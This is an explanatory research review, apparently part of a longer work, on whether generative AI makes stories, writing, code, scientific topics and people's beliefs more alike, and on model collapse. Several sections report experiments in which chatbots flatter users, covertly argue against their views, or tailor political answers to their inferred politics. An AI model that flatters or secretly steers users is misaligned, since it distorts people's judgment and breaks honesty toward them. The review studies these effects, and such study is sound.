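*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an influential early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had access to AI.

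Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and potential as a book. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. With five ideas, these writers caught up with the most creative ones, whose ratings hardly changed.

Stories were also more alike in both groups of writers who received AI ideas. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to score each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, but the scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Writers also stayed close to the ideas they received, which suggests that their plots converged as well as their wording, although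 embeddings cannot fully separate plot from wording.

AI can improve each writer's story while making the stories less varied as a group, because each writer compares the AI's idea only with their own. Suppose 100 writers would each invent a different plot, and readers would rate these plots 5 out of 10 on average. A model then offers each writer one of ten plots that readers would rate 7. Each writer gains two points on average by accepting, but an editor who reads all 100 stories would find only ten plots. No single writer has much reason to refuse, since one refusal would barely increase the variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. The readers in their study could not easily notice the loss of variety, because each saw only six stories.

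Most later experiments had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used AI with people who worked alone. Most of the studies measured similarity in meaning, using software or expert ratings. Work done with AI was more alike, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results) did not explain the difference.

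The average effect was small. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI made people's ideas more alike most strongly when they had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The effect was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken their findings to fixation, a long-known effect in which seeing examples constrains later thinking. Some studies also found that people's ideas remained more alike in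 later tasks without AI, but only a few studies tested this, so the evidence for a lasting change in how people think is still weak.

These comparisons also leave out web search, which many people would use if they didn't have a chatbot. If thousands of people searched for "ways to improve public transport" and copied the first result, their ideas would converge too. A comparison with people who work alone therefore cannot show whether AI narrows ideas more than a search engine does.

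### Style and meaning in ordinary writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Its lead author, Zhivar Sourati, also led the review that warns of homogenised thought. After ChatGPT's launch, variety in writing complexity fell on several online platforms, sharply at first, and greater use of AI continued to predict lower variety afterwards. Because other things changed on these platforms too, the researchers also ran a controlled test.

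When GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 polished or rephrased texts that people had written, the variance in complexity generally fell, by 21% to 50% where the reduction was statistically significant. For example, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045 when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit posts. But the variance sometimes rose, as it did from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of academic texts.

The rewritten texts kept their core meaning, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarised as more similar writing "without changing the overall meaning". But this result compares each rewrite with its own original, and the writers had chosen their ideas before the model rewrote the text. The test therefore could not show whether people who use AI from the start come up with more similar ideas. It supports the narrower conclusion that AI can polish a finished text without losing its main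 points.

Style can also carry information about the author, which AI rewriting made harder to detect. The researchers trained programs to infer authors' traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewrites. On an accuracy score called F1, predictions of political affiliation fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where guessing would score 0.490. Predictions of age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. Programs trained on AI-polished text might recover some of the lost signal. The programs also attributed texts to older people, men and Democrats more often after rewriting.

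Losing such clues protects writers' privacy, but it can also hide useful evidence. Sourati and colleagues give the example of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, whose early signs can include repetition, misspellings and missing words such as "the". A model that tidied their emails would remove these signs. They also argue that differences in style reflect differences in how people think, so uniform prose may indicate uniform thought. The rewriting tests do not establish that link, because the rewriting changed the style but not the ideas.

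University applications provide evidence that ideas can converge even when wording does not. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four US universities before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a wider range of words, but their ideas varied less, both within each essay and between essays. Readers still considered the later essays more creative, apparently because of their varied vocabulary.

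This contradicts the idea that AI affects only style, but it is consistent with the finding that style has become more uniform. If every applicant adopts the same rich vocabulary, each essay contains more distinct words while the essays become more alike in complexity.

However, a comparison over time can also pick up changes other than AI use. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the study, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and pandemic effects. The US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may also have changed what applicants chose to write about. Three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues strengthen the case that AI was responsible, because AI use in those experiments produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas.

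### Choices that people leave to the model

Form is easier to separate from content in computer code, because two programs can use the same variable names but carry out different methods. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people published for 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given problem. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026.

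The habit of using 42 as a random seed has spread widely since ChatGPT appeared. A seed is a setting that lets others reproduce the random numbers a program uses. Programmers usually regard the choice of seed as unimportant, and many pick 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% at ChatGPT's release to 91.9% by May 2026.

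The share had already been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month, which would have taken it to roughly 55%. Burtch's regression implies that the rate increased to about 1.2 points a month after ChatGPT's release. (The article's text gives 0.92, but its table shows that this is the size of the increase, not the new rate.)

Burtch then compared whole programs within each competition in two ways, after hiding the seeds and comments. The first method counted the words and symbols in the code, which captures syntax. The second used embeddings designed for code search, which better capture what a program does. In a test with artificial programs, the first method grouped programs by naming style and the second grouped them by approach. For each method, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs and the effective rank of the set. Like the Vendi score, effective rank estimates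 the number of independent directions in which items vary.

| Measure | Level at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in syntax | 0.777 | −0.0017 |
| Distance in approach | 0.556 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
| Effective rank of syntax | 33.5 | −0.160 |
| Effective rank of approach | 25.2 | +0.044 (not significant) |

Syntax converged on both measures. For approach, the evidence against convergence is stronger on effective rank than on distance. The largest loss of effective rank within the margin of error is less than one direction out of 25 by mid-2026. The margin of error for distance includes a decline of 0.0021 a month, which is steeper than the estimated decline for syntax.

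Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT also converged in syntax but not in approach, so newcomers who relied heavily on AI do not explain the change. However, approaches were slightly more similar in competitions with more AI-written comments. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of submissions with such comments went with a fall of 0.009 in the distance between approaches, about half the fall for syntax.

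Burtch proposes that the choices people leave to the model converge, while those they specify remain varied. A contestant might tell an assistant which learning algorithm to use but not specify the random seed, the variable names or how to load the data. This fits the results, in which variable names and routine code for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

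The same explanation could reconcile the other studies. In the story experiment, GPT-4 supplied the ideas, and the stories became more alike. In the rewriting tests, the model controlled only the wording, so the main ideas survived. If so, asking ChatGPT what to write about would have made applicants' ideas more alike, but asking it only to correct punctuation would not. Nobody has tested this explanation across all these tasks, but an experiment could test it by randomly assigning which decisions people hand over to the model.

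Burtch doesn't expect ideas to stay varied everywhere. Kaggle rewards people who outperform others, and its contestants know enough to choose a method. But a developer who only wants a bug fixed, or someone who believes the assistant knows better, may let it choose the whole approach.

### When AI carries out the whole analysis

By this reasoning, handing an entire research project to AI should make research much more alike. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* by having AI agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied using identical data. They ran two agents 20 times each, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In each run, the agent designed the study, wrote the code and drew a conclusion without human help. They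 then compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

The agents used a variety of methods. Codex's were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried about three times as many versions of the analysis as either, averaging 53 per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. In all three groups, most estimates showed no clear effect of immigration.

Models that tend to repeat themselves can still produce varied analyses, because a long analysis contains many decisions. If an agent faced ten independent decisions and chose its most likely option 80% of the time, it would choose the most likely option all ten times in only about 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰). The agents could also search the web, where the earlier study was available, so some of their variety may have come from the human teams.

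Other figures suggest narrower habits. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of runs. Claude Code ran far more analyses, yet only 3.8% of its estimates showed a clear positive effect, compared with 19.4% for the human teams. Claude Code may have missed reasonable methods that lead to a different answer, or it may have avoided some poor ones. We cannot tell which from the number of analyses, and one research question is not enough to judge agents in general.

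The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. When Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. Researchers who share an expectation could therefore reach the same conclusion from quite different analyses, and counting their methods would not reveal that uniformity.

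### Whether science covers fewer topics

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study that Nature published in 2026. The researchers used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as others and received almost five times as many citations.

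Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by turning papers into embeddings and measuring the width of the region that a batch of papers covered. The region was typically 4.63% narrower for papers that used AI than for those that didn't. The pattern appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The availability of data explained where scientists used AI, while funding and a topic's original importance did not. AI methods need data, so researchers who use them gather around subjects that already have plenty. Data are scarce on how natural phenomena began, so those questions may receive less attention.

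The 4.63% figure is a difference between two sets of papers, and does not show that science as a whole narrowed by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they would narrow science only if they replaced work on other topics. An embedding model may also rate papers that mention neural networks as similar because they share a method, even if they study different things. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data predates chatbots and includes techniques for classifying measurements and recognising images, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when scientists use an assistant to choose questions or write papers.

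Studies of the chatbot era have found less narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It tracked topic diversity with a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often two papers use each word or technical term. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT, as researchers concentrated on deep learning, and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021.

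Papers in the health and life sciences became more alike much faster after 2022, but much of the increase came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles, which journals had increasingly adopted. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 terms used in these statements, most of the increase in similarity disappeared. Without that check, the spread of these statements could have been mistaken for a narrowing of medical research.

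AI's influence on scientists' vocabulary was clearer, though mathematicians' language hardly changed. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore", while 199 became less frequent, including "good". "Delve" surged until 2024 and then dropped sharply, probably because models changed and people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

Individual scientists also seem to be working in more fields. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published in a year rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who entered a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

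Research as a whole can become narrower even when each scientist works on a wider range of topics, for instance if everyone adds machine learning to their usual subject. Zheng and colleagues therefore also examined how papers were spread over more than 3,000 topics. They found that papers in major fields became less concentrated in a few topics after 2022.

AI may not have caused this. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI had already worked across more fields before 2023, although the gap grew afterwards. Teams also became more interdisciplinary, and a paper counts towards every co-author's record, so a biologist who joins a project with two engineers may appear to enter engineering while doing the same work as before.

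*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who draft papers with language models cite more varied earlier work, including books and less-cited documents. They might be searching the literature better, or merely compiling longer reference lists with less reading.

The different results are compatible because applying AI to a large dataset ties a project to subjects with plenty of data, whereas asking an assistant for help can make an unfamiliar field easier to enter. So far, there is little sign that chatbots have narrowed the range of topics scientists study. But the data from Bekkerman and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues end in 2025, and because research can take years to publish, those data mostly reflect projects that began when assistants were much less capable.

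### From ideas to knowledge

None of these studies directly measured epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world. A short story need not make any such claims, and programmers choosing the same seed doesn't reduce what people know. The range of topics studied is a closer but imperfect measure, because papers on the same protein may report different facts and papers on a hundred diseases may repeat the same false assumption. The experiments on ideas are more relevant, especially those on practical problems, because people can't try a solution that nobody has proposed.

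A direct test would be to ask several hundred people to investigate the same factual question, such as why a city floods, with some using an AI assistant, some a search engine, and some both. Checkers would count the distinct accurate claims in each person's report and in each group's reports combined. If AI users each reported 20 accurate claims and searchers only 12, but the AI group reported 60 distinct claims in total and the search group 150, AI would have made individuals better informed and the group less so. A second investigation a month later, without AI, could show whether the effect lasted.

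Until someone runs such a test, the Kaggle study is the closest thing to evidence that shared choices cause harm. During a competition, contestants see how their programs score on one part of the test data, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. Burtch found that scores dropped more from the first part to the hidden part in competitions where submissions were more alike, as would happen if many contestants had fitted their programs to the same quirks of the first part. This is only a correlation, and some competitions may encourage both similar programs and overfitting.

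## Whether AI makes people's beliefs more alike

A chatbot can change what people believe without making their beliefs more alike. If three people rate a policy 1, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale and a chatbot moves each of them up by half a point, the average rises by half a point but their ratings are as far apart as before. If three other people start at 1, 3 and 5 and each moves halfway towards 4, they end up at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their average also rises by half a point, but the distance between the lowest and highest ratings falls from 4 to 2. The chatbot persuades people in both cases but homogenises their opinions only in the second. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from averages alone, so they also need a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average).

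The response scale can create or hide changes in the spread of beliefs. Suppose a chatbot persuades people at 3, 4 and 5 to move up by one point on a scale that ends at 5. The person at 5 can't move higher, so the range shrinks from 2 to 1 only because of the scale's limit. Yes-or-no questions miss changes in how strongly people hold a view. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated statements from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. Highly confident responses shifted the strength of people's beliefs but were less effective at making them change sides, so a yes-or-no survey would have missed some of the effect.

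### Biased suggestions and hidden arguments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had biased its suggestions towards one side. For example, someone writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see suggestions that opposed it. A survey afterwards showed that these participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Most had not noticed the bias or its influence. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Warning people before or after they wrote made no difference.

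The researchers added the bias on purpose, so the experiments show what a company could do with a slanted assistant. Ordinary autocomplete may have a much weaker effect. People can also shift towards the AI's position without becoming more alike. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty each moved half a point towards abolition, they would disagree as much as before. If two companies' assistants had opposite biases, their users could move further apart.

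Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Successful persuasion should bring supporters and opponents closer together, but the arguments moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

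A single open conversation about the policy moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations. It moved initial supporters by 0.42 and initial opponents by 0.22, which implies that it brought the two sides about 0.64 standard deviations closer together. The researchers measured this immediately after the conversation, and some of the effect would probably have faded. In a British experiment reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

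The hidden arguments had little effect partly because people rarely encountered them. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in only 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations with AI, and most of it was practical requests, such as asking for information or help with a text. The experiment by Velez and colleagues cannot show how ordinary chatbot use affects the spread of opinions, because every group used a chatbot.

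### Flattering advice that brought people closer

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who used AI with people who did not. About 1,500 Americans each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a chat of a few minutes with an ordinary AI assistant, or after a chat with one that the researchers had told to support their leaning more.

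The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, chatting with it brought the average choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the 1.03 gap among people who decided alone. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten of these reductions were at least marginally significant.

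Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that the chats would push people's beliefs further apart. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy before asking for this prediction, which may have made the error more common.

The result concerns the gap between two groups, which is only one part of the overall spread. If two people leaning down both choose 3 and two leaning up both choose 7, the gap is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. If they instead choose 1 and 6, and 4 and 9, the gap falls to 3 but the standard deviation rises to 2.9. For two groups of equal size:

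total variance = variance within the groups + gap² / 4

If the variance within the groups stayed the same in the experiment, the smaller gap would lower the overall standard deviation by about 5%, so people would have become only slightly more alike.

Information seems to explain much of the convergence. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Beliefs also converged more when the assistant stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but longer chats were not associated with more convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which is consistent with this explanation.

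### When convergence is learning and when it is a loss

People who learn the same fact should agree more, and nothing of value is lost when they do. But convergence can also make a group worse informed even as each member's answer improves.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, and four people guess 80, 90, 110 and 120. Their guesses are off by 15 on average, but the errors cancel out, so the average guess is right. An AI assistant then tells everyone that the answer is 110, and each person moves halfway towards it. The new guesses are 95, 100, 110 and 115, which are off by only 7.5 on average, but the group's average is now 105. If the assistant had given the correct answer, each person's error would have halved and the group's average would have stayed at 100.

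In experiments on false beliefs, the effect of AI depends heavily on its accuracy. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans used chatbots to check political headlines. The researchers gave the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant by restricting their news sources and changing their instructions. People came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's slant differed from their own politics. However, incorrect and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust in the headlines. The paper cites preliminary evidence that chatbots can increase belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduce it.

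Convergence on questions of value is harder to judge because these questions have no correct answer. In the decision experiment, choices converged about as much on subjective tasks as on objective ones, and people became more confident on both. Someone might give a stranger more money after realising that the experimenters will double the gift, which is a kind of learning. The measured change could be the same for someone who learned nothing about the decision and gave more only because the assistant made it sound normal.

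In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging AI's influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models, either about policy proposals from four earlier polls or about travel. The policy conversations tended to move opinions in the same directions as the polls had, which suggests that people responded to some of the same considerations.

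The spread of opinions (the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10) had fallen by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the AI conversations. This rise was not significantly larger than the change among people who had discussed travel (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (a rise of 0.03).

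One possible reason is that people in a discussion group hear one another's arguments, while chatbot users talk separately and receive replies to their own messages. The subject may also matter. Many of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied involved money or probability, where a user could easily have missed a relevant fact. *DeliberationBench* included proposals on taxes, voting rules and energy policy, on which people may already have had firmer views.

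### Whether chatbots move people towards moderate or expert views

Burn-Murdoch argues in the Financial Times analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that chatbots pull people away from extremes. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions closer to experts' views, on average, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines.

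James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026) that the analysis did not measure any real person's change of mind. By his account, Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the users and calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the initial opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's. With this formula, a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer reduces the spread of opinion by a fifth, whatever the answer is. The analysis is therefore useful evidence about the positions chatbots take, but its estimate of how far they move people follows from the assumed weights.

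A moderate view is also not necessarily the expert view. The typical expert may well favor a tax rate somewhere between those the parties propose, but the expert answer to whether vaccines cause autism is no. A chatbot that moved everyone halfway between yes and no on that question would mislead most of them.

### Flattery and tailored answers

A chatbot that tells everyone they are right could keep people's beliefs apart or push them further apart. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political topics such as gun control, abortion and immigration. Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. But Conlon and Schwardmann point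 out that standard models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes.

In both studies, the facts or arguments the assistant presented influenced people's views more than its flattery did. In the political experiments, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. In the decision experiment, convergence depended more on the share of supporting arguments than on flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the assistant to be more supportive, that share rose from 62% to 77% and the convergence disappeared. Even then, people did not end up further apart than those who had decided alone.

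Companies might make assistants more sycophantic to please users, but there is little sign of this so far. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no increase in sycophancy since 2024. Participants also rated the more supportive assistant as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer an agreeable chatbot to an argumentative one without wanting more agreement than they already get.

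AI may make people's beliefs less alike in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict. If both sides of a quarrel consult such an assistant, each may become more certain that the other is at fault, and their beliefs would then differ more even though neither had learned anything new about what happened.

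Assistants can also tailor their answers to what they know about a user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, GPT took each user's side and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, while Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same position. Such tailoring could preserve disagreement about abortion while spreading a common view of climate science.

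Models can tailor their answers even on subjects the user has never mentioned. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) reports that ChatGPT inferred people's politics from its memory and custom instructions, then adapted its answers to unrelated questions. Törnberg and Schimmel showed that stating a party preference can also reverse a model's answers to survey questions.

Tailored answers do not necessarily change people's minds more than general ones. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite earlier research in which personalising political arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. In their own experiment, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for five days. Repeated use explained most of the changes in how useful and how close the AI seemed to them, whether or not it knew anything about them. The experiment did not test whether their beliefs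 became more varied.

### Different models for different audiences

People with different politics may also choose different models. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected ratings from 7,434 people and found that liberals approved of most models' ordinary answers more than conservatives did. Grok was the exception, although its slant varied by issue.

When each audience has its own model, views can converge within each audience but still move apart overall. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, people at 3 and 5 use a model at 2, while people at 5 and 7 use a model at 8. If everyone moves halfway towards their model, the first pair ends at 2.5 and 3.5, and the second at 6.5 and 7.5. The distance within each pair falls from 2 to 1, while the distance between the two pairs' averages rises from 2 to 4.

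*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a political split between AI models could grow. It cites an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If companies train each model on its own users' feedback, the models could move further apart and attract even more divided audiences.

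To test the training step, the researchers made two copies of each of three small models. They trained one copy on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on simulated feedback that was 90% Republican. Depending on the model, the two copies chose different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. With less intensive training, the copies of two of the models differed on fewer than 4% of questions.

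Companies could prevent most of this by pooling feedback. In a smaller test with one model, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when they learned from separate audiences and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, so these figures show that the mechanism can work, but they don't measure how fast today's models are separating. Pooling also involves a trade-off, because it removes a cause of political division by keeping the models more alike.

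### Evidence from whole populations

None of these experiments measured how the spread of beliefs in a whole population changed as people began to use AI. The closest evidence is about what people write. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that online political discussions became more ideologically polarised after ChatGPT's release, but also more civil. Comments written with AI were closer to the political stance of the post they answered than the writer's usual position was. This could increase polarisation if people mostly reply to posts they already agree with. But people who comment on politics online are an unusual group, and a change in their comments need not reflect a change in their beliefs.

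Most of the research also concerns politics, which rarely comes up in conversations with AI. People ask far more often about health, work, cooking or how something functions. They may have weaker opinions on these subjects and accept an answer more readily, so their beliefs could converge without changing the results of political surveys.

A better study would follow several thousand people for a year or more. A typical group of non-users would be hard to find because so many people already use AI, but researchers could pay a random half of regular users to stop and use web search instead. Participants would answer the same questions every few months. Some questions would have a known answer, some would ask for opinions, and some would be open-ended so that researchers could count the distinct accurate claims in each group's answers.

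Researchers should ask some questions twice, a few days apart, to separate real differences of opinion from random variation in people's answers. If AI users answered more consistently from one time to the next, their opinions would look more alike even if their beliefs had not changed.

The researchers could also compare how much users converge on questions where the leading assistants agree and on questions where they differ. If assistants make beliefs more alike, users should converge most where the assistants agree, and they should move towards the assistants' answer. A general trend in public opinion would be less likely to produce this pattern.

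The study would need a large sample to detect a small effect. If answers followed a bell curve, it would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation, roughly the size that the decision experiment implies. Assigning whole schools or towns instead of individuals would require more people, but it might still be worthwhile, because people who give up AI can pick up its claims from friends who still use it, which would hide part of the effect.

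Researchers should also report how much beliefs vary within countries separately from how much they vary between countries. If people in Brazil and France rely on the same few models, average opinion in the two countries could become more similar even as people within either country disagree more with each other.

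## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote

By August 2026, about a quarter of the text pages in Common Crawl contained AI writing, and people also repeat AI models' answers in text they write themselves. If each model slightly narrows the range of what it learned, and the next model learns from that narrower text, small losses could build up over generations.

### Why rare content goes first

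Suppose 1% of all texts contain a certain claim. A random sample of 100 texts will miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that learns only from a sample without the claim can reproduce it only by inventing it, and the same is true of a later model that learns only from the first one's output. A claim that appears in half of all texts will almost certainly appear in the sample.

The risk of losing the claim grows with each generation. If each generation learns from 100 texts by the previous one and copies their proportions perfectly, the claim has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. In the chains of models where it survives, it has usually become more common by luck, and its average share is about 6%. The average share across all chains is still 1%, so an analyst who checked only that average would not notice that most chains had lost the claim.

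Chance matters less in a corpus of billions of pages. Even with 10,000 texts, the 1% claim is safe, and the 37% risk applies only to a claim that appears in about one text in 10,000. A model's preference for common answers is a bigger problem, because more data does not correct it. Suppose 90% of texts give one explanation of an event and 10% give another, and each generation squares the odds, as post-training can do. The rarer explanation's share falls to 1.2% in the first generation and 0.015% in the second.

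### Model collapse and the reply to it

According to Hodel and West, Shumailov and colleagues first formalised model collapse in a 2024 paper in Nature and demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters. They traced it to three kinds of error: a finite sample leaves things out, a model may be unable to represent everything in the sample, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Peterson describes an early stage, in which rare content at the edges of the distribution disappears, and a late stage, in which the output narrows around something that no longer resembles the original distribution.

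The most severe results come from experiments that replace most or all of the human text with model text. On the web, new text is mostly added to old text, and later studies found much less damage when human text stayed in the mix. Human text keeps rare claims available to later models. In the example above, if human originals still make up a tenth of the pool and no model still produces the 1% claim, the claim remains in 0.1% of texts. A sample of 100 texts will miss it 90% of the time, but ten such samples will include it at least once 63% of the time, so the loss is no longer permanent.

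This reply has largely answered the fear that AI models will soon break down from training on their own output. Developers now deliberately train on selected model text, and in three of four model families the newer models made more varied claims than their predecessors. The reply does not rule out a slow loss of rare content, which tests of mathematics or programming would not detect. Hodel and West note that fresh human text, filtering and more varied data all reduce collapse but in most experiments do not prevent it entirely. Peterson cites a study of an image generator in which even small amounts of synthetic data did harm. Researchers also have no agreed definition of collapse, so one who denies a total breakdown and another who reports a gradual decline may both be right.

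Keeping human text helps only if people wrote it independently. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which studies models that retrieve documents they wrote, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them unaided. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but the list came from the model. Writers who copy Google's top results cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. With retrieval, a model can also find the article and repeat its list the same day, without being retrained.

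### When cheap answers crowd out rare knowledge

Peterson built a simulation to find out when people would make the effort to look for rare knowledge. The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Members of a community choose between traditional research, which can reach any part of the curve, and a cheaper AI-assisted method, which reaches only the middle. They choose whichever they expect to give the better return, and revise their expectations as they see results.

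What they learn also becomes public. Peterson estimates public knowledge from the community's 100 most recent finds, so an idea that nobody has looked up lately drops out. He then measures how far public knowledge is from the truth with the Hellinger distance. In its simplest form, where pᵢ is an idea's true share and qᵢ its share of public knowledge, this is:

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

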